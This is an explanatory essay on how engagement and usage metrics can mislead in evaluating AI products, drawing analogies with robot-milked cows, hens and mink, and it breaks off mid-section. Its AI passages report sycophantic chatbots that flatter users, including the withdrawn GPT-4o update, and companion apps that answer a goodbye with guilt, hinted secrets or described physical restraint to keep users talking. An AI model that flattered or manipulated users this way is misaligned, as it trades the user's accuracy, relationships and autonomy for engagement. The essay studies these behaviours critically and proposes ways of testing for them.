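Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can work as an attached reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

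Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it. The company's automated tests of behaviour also generally looked good, although none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and now says that this was the wrong decision.

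The user test compared two whole versions of the model. The update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made it more agreeable. The test could show that people liked the update, but not whether they liked it for better answers or for more flattering ones. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence that users approved because of the flattery.

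In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but not if they go on enjoying it. OpenAI later committed to letting testers' judgement block a launch even when user tests look good, which deals with the problem more directly.

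When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it ran a crude removal test on all its users. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes an uproar over the loss of not just a convenient tool but a model with which people had formed emotional bonds. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but later set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) puts at perhaps 100,000 people, and some of them complained that its successor had a cold personality. The model's manner was evidently a large part of what attracted these users. However, they were a small, self-selected group, and the models differed in more than warmth.

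### Experiments that vary the flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model either to endorse or to disapprove of what the participant had done.

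Participants who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. A company that tested both versions on its users and kept the one they were more inclined to use again would have kept the one that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

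Another of the experiments came closer to removing one part at a time. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where readers of an online forum judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply from an AI. The researchers independently varied whether the reply was approving or disapproving and whether its style was warm or neutral and machine-like. The AI's verdict affected whether people wanted to return, but warmth had no detectable effect on this after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

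These experiments have two limitations as tests of an attached reward. They had no neutral version, so part of the 13 per cent could come from people avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The verdict is also part of the advice, so changing it changes the service as well as the reward. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who had been right.

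In a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a model: one that supported their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

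In a separate experiment by the same team, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the supportive or the neutral version. Those with the supportive version felt more cared for and validated, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how much practical advice and new perspective they thought they got. Both results suggest that what drew people was the feeling of being understood.

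More flattery does not always attract more people. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter heavily. The fourth had no such instructions. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version was still right 81.9 per cent of the time, the version without instructions 59.6 per cent, the mild flatterer 44.7 per cent and the heavy flatterer 8.7 per cent.

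Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated those three about the same, even though the heavily flattering version had given way almost every time in the separate tests. The version without instructions already agreed with people a great deal, so more flattery may have made no noticeable difference. Participants may also not have noticed the loss of accuracy, since they were discussing matters of opinion such as the four-day week.

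People in this experiment did not exchange significantly more messages with the versions they approved of more. They exchanged between 3.3 and 3.6 messages per discussion with every version, so a company that tracked only message counts would have found no significant difference between an assistant that held to correct answers and one that abandoned them. A companion experiment with 198 people writing emails also found no detectable difference between the versions in the quality of the final emails.

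Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers one way to separate the two by dividing sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People were more inclined to use a chatbot the more excited they found it (a correlation of about 0.3), and less inclined the more obsequious they found it (about −0.2). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with intended use.

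That last result looks inconsistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that endorsement brings people back. The difference may be whether users notice that the chatbot is agreeing uncritically. People who rate its agreement as uncritical have noticed, but Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the endorsing model as objective or fair.

Warning users about a chatbot's flattery makes them slightly less inclined to return, but doesn't reduce the flattery's influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their intention to return by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, but they were about as convinced that they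 were right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A fall in use after a warning is therefore poor evidence that the people who keep using the system are any safer.

### Messages that hold users back at goodbye

Companion apps, which let users talk with an artificial friend or partner, are a cleaner case because a single message can increase use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user on six apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app.

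On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies included an attempt to keep the user from leaving. Some appealed to guilt, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so artificial companions can be built without them.

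To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies modelled on the apps' own, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

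| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 70 |

The conversations differed systematically only in the reply to the goodbye, so the researchers can attribute the extra messages to that reply. People who were told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, and anger helped to explain why people answered the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57. They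 also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of these, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

Replies that hinted at one more thing kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit, so a company that waited for complaints or cancellations might never find a reason to remove them. An evaluator should therefore count messages sent after a goodbye separately and not treat them as evidence that the user wanted a longer conversation. This will catch only some cases, because users said an explicit goodbye in between 12 and 23 per cent of conversations across the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined. The experiments also covered single, paid sessions, so they did not test whether the same replies would bring people back the next day.

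### Is a pleasant reward a benefit in itself?

A defender of these products could argue that pleasantness is good for people. Concentrate is food, and a cow that enjoys it benefits whether or not she likes being milked. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot benefits too. If user welfare includes feelings, an evaluator cannot just exclude the attached reward when measuring how much a system benefits its users.

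This is a fair point, and some users make it themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) classifies about 10 per cent of the discussions it covers as positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, including one in which a mental health professional defended the affirming style. An adviser's manners also matter. Naveed and Fain's participants felt less respected by the accurate version, and that is a real fault even when the advice is correct.

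But a company that relies on this argument has to change its claim. If people return to an essay assistant for the praise, that is some evidence that they enjoy praise, but not that the comments improve their essays. The argument does not apply to manipulative farewells, which kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable.

The company would also need to know how long the good feeling lasts. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 adults to a supportive, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with the supportive AI felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one, but their emotional wellbeing was not detectably different. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had chosen topics where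 uncritical support was especially likely to do harm, so ordinary use may be more benign.

Users could often have the pleasant part of a system without the rest, as the Dutch cows did when they could reach the concentrate feeder without passing through the robot. Cheng and colleagues wrote replies that were warm in tone but told people they were in the wrong. A company could give a random half of its users an assistant that replies this way and the other half a flattering one. If both groups felt equally well a month later, but the first group had reconciled after more of their quarrels, the flattery would be hard to defend as a benefit.

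## Check who uses the system less, who uses it more, and why

A cow may want the feed in a milking robot but not go to get it because walking hurts. Lameness, an abnormal gait usually caused by a painful foot or leg, is common in dairy herds. *Behavioural changes in dairy cows with lameness in an automatic milking system* (Miguel-Pacheco, Kaler and colleagues) cites surveys that found it in 28 to 37 per cent of cows in Britain, Canada and Chile.

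How often a cow visits the robot depends on her ability as well as her motivation. Suppose a visit is worth *v* to her, and the burden of getting there, in pain, effort and waiting, is *c*. She goes when *v* is greater than *c*. A sore foot raises *c*, so she visits less often even though the robot is worth as much to her as before. A farmer cannot tell from the visit count alone whether she likes the robot less or finds it harder to reach.

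People may also use an assistant less because they find it hard to use. Someone with a tremor may find typing difficult, and someone who reads slowly may give up on an assistant that answers in long paragraphs. An evaluator who treated low use as a sign of low benefit would conclude that these people had little to gain from the assistant, though they might gain more than most if it were easier for them to use.

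### Lame cows visit the robot less often

In *Is lameness a welfare problem in dairy farms with automatic milking systems?* (2003), Klaas, Rousing and colleagues studied eight Danish farms with free traffic. A vet visited each farm four times, examined 40 or 50 randomly chosen cows, and found lameness in about 14 per cent of the examinations. Sound cows were milked more often than lame ones, with an odds ratio of 2.0. If half the lame cows were milked at least three times a day, for example, that ratio would mean that two-thirds of similar sound cows were too. The confidence interval was 1.1 to 4.1, so the share of sound cows in this example could be anywhere from 52 to 80 per cent.

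The robots on these farms offered each cow up to 9 kg of concentrate a day, so a lame cow that didn't visit could miss a large part of her ration. Klaas and colleagues suggest that such a cow may stay away even when she is hungry.

Their abstract and results section differ on two points. According to the abstract, 5 to 28 per cent of cows were lame, depending on the herd, and cows in early lactation or with high yields were at greater risk. In the results section, the range is 7.1 to 17.8 per cent, and neither lactation stage nor yield significantly affected the risk. The abstract describes its risk factors as preliminary, so the results section is probably the later version. Both sections report that lame cows were milked less often, and the analysis behind that finding accounted for yield and lactation stage.

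*Associations between lameness and production, feeding and milking attendance of Holstein cows* (Bach, Dinares and colleagues, 2007) followed 120 cows for eight months. One observer scored every cow's gait twice a week on a five-point scale. Cows with worse scores visited the milking robot less, and workers had to fetch them more often. Lameness affected first-time mothers more than older cows. Because each cow was scored many times, the researchers could account for lasting differences between cows, such as a general tendency to visit often.

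Miguel-Pacheco and colleagues compared 38 pairs of cows on a British farm for 24 hours. Each pair had one lame cow and one sound cow from the same pen, with similar yields and at similar stages of lactation. The lame cows averaged 2.8 milkings and the sound cows 3.2. The gap was largest between midnight and 6 a.m., when a lame cow's odds of coming for milking were a third of a sound cow's.

Taken at face value, the visit totals in the manuscript suggest that lame cows use the robot more, contrary to its averages. It lists 164 visits by lame cows and 140 by sound ones, including refusals. Without refusals, there were 122 milkings for the lame cows and 108 for the sound cows, or 3.2 and 2.8 per cow. These figures match the averages only if someone swapped the group labels. The same labels appear in the first author's doctoral thesis, Miguel Pacheco (2015), *Behavioural changes caused by lameness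 and lameness treatment in dairy cows*. The error is probably in the totals, since the analysis by time of day also shows lame cows visiting less often.

The largest of these studies, van den Borne, Di Giacinto Villalobos and Hogeveen (2022), *Disentangling the relationships between lameness, milking frequency and milk production*, covered 1,608 cows in 87 Dutch herds. About 27 per cent of the cows were mildly lame and 11 per cent severely lame, and both groups visited the robot less often than cows that were not lame. Severe lameness reduced milk production by 3.9 kg per cow per day. The researchers attribute 2.5 kg of this to fewer milkings and the other 1.4 kg to more direct effects of lameness.

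They got this split from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate step. It relies on the assumption that fewer milkings lower the yield, not the reverse. But where the software takes predicted yield into account, a lame cow may get fewer milkings because she is eating less and so producing less, in which case the 2.5 kg figure is too high.

### Pain, appetite and rank

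In all four studies, lame cows visited less, but none of the studies can show that pain keeps them away, because the researchers did not decide which cows went lame and lame cows differ from sound ones in other ways.

A lame cow may be less hungry. Bach and colleagues found that cows with worse gaits also ate less and spent less time eating. Miguel-Pacheco and colleagues filmed ten severely lame cows and ten sound ones at the feed trough. The lame cows ate for an average of 192 minutes a day over 16 meals, and the sound cows for 264 minutes over 27 meals.

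The comparison with the trough is useful because no cow gets milked there. If lame cows had avoided only the robot, they might have disliked something about it, such as having to stand still during milking. Since they also went to the trough less, the problem is probably more general. But a cow has to walk and stand to use either one, and she gets food from both, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether pain or poor appetite kept lame cows away. Miguel-Pacheco and colleagues mention an earlier study in which lame cows may have made up for shorter meals by eating faster, which would suggest they were still hungry.

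The gap at night is better evidence that the effort of getting up matters. On the British farm, workers pushed feed back within the cows' reach several times between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., which tends to get cows to stand. A cow that is already standing can walk to the robot without the effort of getting up. At night nobody pushed up the feed, so a cow with a sore foot had less reason to get up. The researchers proposed this explanation but did not test it. A farmer could test it by pushing up the feed at 2 a.m. on alternate weeks and checking whether lame cows visit the robot more at night during those weeks.

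Social rank may also explain part of the difference. Forsberg's low-ranked cows queued longer than high-ranked ones, and Miguel-Pacheco's review of earlier research includes a herd in which low-ranked cows waited an average of 69 minutes and high-ranked cows 3.5 minutes. In another study, low-ranked cows were less likely than others to stay free of lameness while the herd lived indoors. If low rank leads to both lameness and long queues, lame cows will visit less even if lameness itself has no effect on their visits. The 38 pairs in Miguel-Pacheco's study were not matched for rank.

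It is also hard to tell why one group of people uses an AI product less. Suppose older customers seldom use a bank's chatbot. They may find the text too small, have simpler accounts and fewer questions, or prefer to speak to a person. The bank could check whether these customers use its website, as Miguel-Pacheco and colleagues checked the feed trough. If these customers use the website often but avoid the chatbot, small text and a lack of questions become less likely explanations.

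### Fetching hides the cows that have stopped coming

On the Danish farms, workers usually fetched any cow that had gone 14 hours without milking, so a cow that stopped visiting the milking robot on her own still appeared in its records. Klaas and colleagues point out that lameness might have had a greater effect on the number of milkings if workers hadn't fetched cows. As a cow becomes lamer, more of her milkings happen because a worker fetched her.

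The number of fetched cows can reveal the problem, but not reliably. Bach and colleagues found over eight months that lame cows were fetched more often than sound ones. On the farm Miguel-Pacheco studied, workers fetched five lame cows and four sound ones during 24 hours of observation. One day is a short time to detect a difference, and the lameness there may have been too mild for the farmer to notice.

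An average can hide a lot. Suppose a farm has 100 cows and two milking robots. In March none of the cows are lame, and each comes to be milked 2.8 times a day on her own. In April ten go lame and come only 0.4 times a day on their own. The other 90 find the robots less busy and come 3.0 times. Workers fetch the lame cows as needed so that each is milked twice a day.

| Daily average per cow in April | Came without help | Fetched | Recorded |
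|---|---|---|---|
| 90 sound cows | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 lame cows | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Whole herd | 2.74 | 0.16 | 2.90 |

The recorded average has risen from 2.80 to 2.90, although a tenth of the herd has nearly stopped coming on its own. Excluding the fetched milkings would do little to reveal this. The average would then be 2.74, only 2 per cent lower than in March, while the lame cows' own visits have fallen by 86 per cent.

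The length of the fetch list might not alarm the farmer either. In *Robot cows are on the move* (Hoard's Dairyman), dairy consultant Jack Rodenburg says 2 to 10 per cent of cows on robot farms typically need fetching, so ten cows in 100 is within the usual range. The farmer would need to notice that the same ten cows were on the list every day. Comparing each cow's unforced visits with her count a month earlier would reveal the problem at once.

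Milking frequency varies widely within real herds too. On the Brazilian farm that Szambelan and colleagues studied, 37 per cent of cows had two milkings a day or fewer, well below the herd's average. The researchers had no records of lameness, so they could not tell how many of these cows had trouble walking.

A high count can mislead in the same way. First-time mothers on that farm were milked more often than older cows, 2.84 times a day compared with about 2.7. They also started earlier in the morning, which Szambelan and colleagues think could be because workers were fetching them. So the group that seemed keenest on the robot may have included many cows that had to be brought to it.

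Suppose a council runs a chatbot for people claiming benefits, with 10,000 users who each open it five times a month. A redesign stops it from working with screen readers, and 200 blind users give up. Average use falls only from 5.0 to 4.9 sessions a month. Software companies send reminders to bring users back. If the council then emails its inactive users, and each of the 200 blind users tries once more and fails, the log records another 200 sessions. The council should compare each person's use before and after the redesign, and count visits that follow a reminder separately.

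### Treat the pain, then count again

An experiment could separate ability from motivation by relieving the pain and changing nothing else. A researcher would select lame cows that had cut down their visits and randomly give each one a painkiller or an injection of salt water. Neither the farm staff nor the people analysing the records would know which cow got which. The researcher would then count the visits each cow made without help.

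If visits recovered only in the painkiller group, pain had been keeping those cows away. If their gait improved but their visits did not, poor appetite, fear of other cows or a lost habit would become more likely explanations. If neither improved, the drug had probably not relieved enough pain to test whether pain was the cause. The researcher would also need to give the painkiller to some cows that were not lame, to check whether it made all cows more active or hungrier.

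Miguel Pacheco's thesis includes the closest thing to this experiment. She randomly assigned newly lame cows on two farms to one of four treatments: hoof trimming alone, or trimming with a block fixed to the foot to take weight off the sore claw, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, or both. She compared 84 treated cows with 79 sound ones for five days and found that no treatment changed the number of milkings.

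This result does not show that pain is unimportant, because the painkiller had no shortfall in visits to correct. On the day before treatment, the lame and sound cows both had a median of three milkings. Most of the lame cows were only mildly lame and had become so within the previous two weeks. Miguel Pacheco suggests that cows may visit less only when lameness is more severe or has lasted longer, which could explain why she found a gap in the earlier study but not in this one.

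The trial had other limits as a test of ability. Every lame cow had her hooves trimmed, which alone might relieve some pain, so none went untreated. Each treatment group had between 16 and 24 cows, too few to detect a small effect. Workers also pushed cows into the robot on more than a quarter of the observed days. The analysis adjusted for this, but the outcome was still the number of milkings, not unforced visits.

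Other researchers have run better-controlled trials of painkillers but did not count robot visits. *Use of validated objective methods of locomotion characteristics and weight distribution* describes one in which 41 lame cattle randomly received either ketoprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, or salt water. Nobody who gave the injections or analysed the data knew which animals had received the drug. The researchers measured how the cattle walked and spread their weight before the injection, then one hour and 18 hours after it. Between measurements the cattle stayed in small pens, so they had no robot to visit.

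A longer trial could use records that farms already keep. In *Effects of routine treatment with nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs at calving*, Wilson, Green and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned cows to different treatment plans and tracked their lameness and the time until farmers culled them. They estimate that their most effective plan would cut the share of lame cows in a herd by about 10 percentage points compared with conventional best practice. On a farm with robots, a similar trial could also show whether treated cows made more visits on their own, if workers recorded which cows they fetched.

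In *Unlocking insights*, Gislon, Bava and colleagues (2024) analysed the abstracts of 427 papers on health, welfare and behaviour in robot-milked herds. Over the years, researchers moved from topics such as cow traffic and feeding towards using the robots' data to detect stress and disease early. They now often treat a change in a cow's records as a possible symptom. When someone's use of a product changes suddenly, the company could likewise look for a cause before concluding that the person's preferences have changed.

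For an AI product, the equivalent of a painkiller is any change that makes the product easier to use but no more attractive. The bank could randomly offer half of its older customers larger text and a button that reads answers aloud. If those customers began to use the chatbot as much as younger ones, the bank would know that the design had been keeping them away. If they could now read the answers easily but used the chatbot no more than before, they may not want it, and the bank should keep its telephone line open.

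### When users come more because something is wrong

Lameness lowers a cow's use of the robot, but other problems can raise it. Klaas and colleagues regard the number of milkings partly as a sign of hunger, since cows come mainly for the concentrate. If a farmer put too little food in the trough, the cows would have more reason to visit the robot. In the terms used above, hunger raises *v*, because the feed is worth more to a hungry cow. She is better off for getting it, but her extra visits do not mean that she is doing better than a well-fed cow that comes less often.

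Loneliness could affect chatbot use in a similar way. A lonely person may get more out of talking to a chatbot than someone with a busy social life, and has fewer people to talk to. She may use it a lot because her life is going badly, whether or not the chatbot makes it better or worse.

Recent survey evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33 per cent had an AI companion, and those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest. Lonely people may seek out companions, time with a companion may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may cause both.

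The survey does count against the common picture of AI companion users as people without friends. About 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7 per cent all had an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33 per cent who did, so roughly four in five companion users, or more, had a close friend in person. They may still have felt lonely despite having friends.

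Following the same people over time can help establish which came first. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults who had taken part in a 2024 experiment on the social and emotional use of AI. The participants had reported their loneliness in June 2024, before the experiment began. In August 2025 they answered questions about problematic AI use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life.

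People who were lonelier in August 2025 also reported more problematic use at that time (a correlation of 0.29). But loneliness in June 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use fourteen months later (0.03). It did not predict how often people used AI either. That correlation was −0.12, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, where the threshold is about 0.19 in either direction.

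If loneliness had a strong and lasting effect on AI use, earlier loneliness scores should probably have predicted later problematic use. Loneliness could still have a short-term effect, because someone who was lonely in June 2024 might have had plenty of company a year later. Problematic use may also make people lonelier, which would explain why Suh and colleagues found a link between the two only when they measured both at the same time. They did not measure problematic use earlier, so they could not check whether it came before the loneliness.

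People's reasons for using AI were a better predictor. Participants who reported any use for company in August 2024 scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later, as did those who reported any use to escape from their problems. But some of them may already have had trouble controlling their use in 2024. More practical motives, such as finding information, also predicted problematic use, and the study was too small to show whether any motive mattered more than the others.

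Suh and colleagues estimate that 60 per cent of the link between overall motivation and problematic use ran through emotional use, meaning use of AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties. How often people used AI accounted for 18 per cent of the link when the researchers analysed it on its own. They measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot say which led to the other. The two measures may also overlap, because the researchers took most of their items on problematic use from a questionnaire that counts turning to ChatGPT for relief from helplessness or anxiety as a symptom.

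### What the heaviest users have in common

Frequent use and problematic use are related but distinct. In Suh and colleagues' survey, they had a correlation of 0.44, so differences in frequency accounted for about a fifth of the variation in problematic use. For example, someone who uses AI all day to write software may have no trouble stopping at the end of the workday.

Still, a company should look at its heaviest users separately, because they may want something different from everyone else. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues in which emotional conversations seemed concentrated among the more engaged users. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, particularly if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. These are correlations, and people who were already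 unhappy may have sought out intensive use.

A small group like this can greatly affect the usage figures. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 950 open it four times a week and 50 very lonely people open it 40 times a week. Average use is 5.8 sessions a week, and the lonely 5 per cent account for about a third of all sessions. Then the company adds a feature that helps people find local clubs, and the 50 lonely users make friends and cut their use to ten sessions a week. Average use falls by about a quarter, to 4.3 sessions, so a team that judged the feature by engagement would remove it.

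A team can also make the opposite mistake. If some users become more isolated and start using the app more, average use rises and the team may conclude that the product has improved. An evaluator who sees only the average can't distinguish this from a real improvement that led everyone to use the app slightly more.

### Testing whether loneliness drives use

An evaluator can test whether loneliness drives people's use of a chatbot by relieving the loneliness and seeing whether use falls. The company that runs the chatbot could recruit lonely users who agree to share their usage records, and offer a random half of them a place in a weekly walking group. If the group made them less lonely and they then used the chatbot less than the other half did, loneliness had probably been driving some of their use.

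The walks would also take up time that people might have spent with the chatbot, so the comparison group should get an equally long solo activity, such as an audio tour of the same route. Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot or go without one address the reverse question, whether chatbot use changes loneliness.

A cheaper method would be to ask the same people every Sunday how lonely they had been that week, then compare each person's lonelier weeks with their other weeks. If use tended to rise in the week after a lonely one, the loneliness would at least have come before the increase in use. This method rules out lasting differences between people, such as shyness, as an explanation, but not events that affect both loneliness and use. After a break-up, for example, someone might feel lonely and also have more free evenings.

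Distress can also reduce use. A person with severe depression may stop opening apps altogether, just as a lame cow stays lying down. Studies also lose such people easily. Of the 149 people who completed the 2024 experiment, 35 did not take part in Suh and colleagues' follow-up. Of those 35, 74 per cent had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47 per cent of those who stayed. A company that surveys only its current users will miss such people, so it should also contact a random sample of those who have stopped and ask them why.

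## Measure what the user will give up for access

Someone who opens a chatbot every day might struggle without it, or might hardly notice if it disappeared. Her visits look the same in either case because she gives up almost nothing to open it. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by requiring more time, effort or money for access and recording how much she will give up.

Preference tests, like visit counts, don't measure how strong a preference is. Fraser and Matthews note that preferring grapes to cherries is very different from preferring a house to a dungeon, yet an animal could choose the better option every time in both cases. The tests also easily detect preferences that hardly matter, because researchers usually offer both options to the same animals, at the same time and in nearly the same place. This removes so much random variation that even a slight preference can be statistically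 significant. A company that compares two versions of an assistant on ten million people will likewise find statistically significant preferences that hardly any of them care about.

### Litter against food

The simplest way to test the strength of a preference is to see whether the animal will learn a task to get what it prefers. Dawkins and Beardsley tested whether hens would peck a key or break a light beam to enter a cage with litter. An animal that learns such a task has more than a trivial preference, but the test gives no scale for comparing preferences.

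To estimate how strongly hens want litter for dust-bathing, Dawkins trained them to choose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but no litter. She then tested them after zero, three or twelve hours without food. Their motivation to dust-bathe was about as strong as their motivation to eat after three hours without food, which suggests that they wanted litter, but not desperately. In another experiment, hens worked as hard for a nest box as they did for food after 20 hours without eating.

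Dawkins also limited the hens' time with food and litter. She put them in two connected cages, one with food and water and the other with litter, for two, four or eight hours a day. They had no food or litter for the rest of the day. With eight hours, they spent considerable time in the litter, but with only two, they gave up some of their litter time to eat. Dawkins found no evidence in either experiment that hens treat litter as a necessity, though she called the results preliminary.

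*Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994) reports, by contrast, that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. The results may differ partly because of what the hens could see. *Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008), a review of such experiments, notes that hens tend to do little work for litter unless it is visible while they work. People might likewise put a higher price on an assistant if they had just looked through a year of their conversations with it.

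### Three measures of demand

In a demand test, the researcher raises the price of a resource and records how much of it the animal still obtains. The price is usually work, such as pressing a lever or pushing a heavy door. Plotting the quantity *Q* against the price *P* gives a demand curve, from which researchers can calculate several measures of motivation.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price:

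*ε* = d ln *Q* / d ln *P*

Elasticity of demand is normally negative, because animals take less as the work required per unit rises. If elasticity is between 0 and −1, demand is inelastic, meaning a small increase in the work per unit reduces the quantity taken by a smaller percentage, so the animal does more work in total. If elasticity is below −1, demand is elastic and total work falls.

The reservation price is the highest price a user will pay for access. To find it, a researcher can keep raising the price until the user stops paying.

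Consumer surplus is the amount an individual would have been willing to pay beyond what it actually paid. If *p* is the current price and *r* is the reservation price, at which the quantity falls to zero, then

*CS* = ∫ *Q*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *p* to *x* = *r*.

Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve and above the current price. For a single subscription, it is the most the user would pay minus the price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant that costs $20 has a surplus of $10 a month. If she gets the same assistant free, her surplus is $30 a month.

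### Pigs and mink

Matthews and Ladewig (1994), in *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, had pigs work for food, for contact with another pig or simply for a door to open. The pigs pressed a plate with their noses, and the number of presses required for each reward rose in steps from 1 to 30. When food required more presses, the pigs pressed more and got a fairly constant amount. When contact with another pig required more presses, they did not press enough to make up the difference, so they got less contact. Demand was least elastic for food and most elastic for door opening.

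Pigs may care more about company than this result suggests, because they could meet the other pig only briefly through a small opening. Patterson-Kane and colleagues think that barriers between animals probably lead many experiments to underestimate social motivation. What an animal will give up shows how much it values the version of the resource in the experiment. Similarly, a person's bid for a chatbot with a ten-message limit would be a poor guide to what they would pay for one without a limit.

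The best-known demand test involved mink, which fur farmers keep in small wire cages. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough published it as *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a manuscript version, describes how eight male and eight female mink each lived in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One compartment contained a pool with 20 centimetres of water. Five others contained a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a tunnel, and novel objects such as traffic cones, and the last was empty. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push open a door. The researchers weighted the doors with up to 1.25 kg and kept each weight in place for seven days.

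The empty compartment showed how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. They worked hardest for the pool, which ranked first on total work, reservation price and consumer surplus, and had the least elastic demand.

The researchers then blocked 14 of the mink from one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by an average of 50 per cent when the mink lost access to food and 34 per cent when they lost the pool. It did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, add that mink kept trying to reach the food and the pool, but not the other resources.

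Mason and colleagues describe the cortisol responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable. The manuscript reports the difference as non-significant, with a *t* value of 2.47, but in a paired test with 14 animals, a value above about 2.16 would normally be significant. Unless the figure is a misprint, losing the pool may have been less stressful than losing food. Cortisol also helps the body release energy, and it rose most in the mink that became more active, so the rise may not purely reflect distress. Even so, the mink's cortisol rose when they lost the resource they worked hardest for, but not when they lost the less valued resources tested.

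This result also doesn't fully support the claim that farmed mink are frustrated, because the mink in the experiment had used a pool for weeks before they lost it, whereas a farmed mink has never had one. Mason and colleagues can reply that their animals grew up in ordinary farm cages and still worked hard to swim once they had the chance. But losing something can be quite different from never having had it, and this also applies to people who lose access to an AI assistant.

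### When the measures disagree

The pool ranked first by every measure, but the measures do not always give the same ranking. Suppose an animal can work for two resources, A and B, and a researcher tests each at three amounts of required work.

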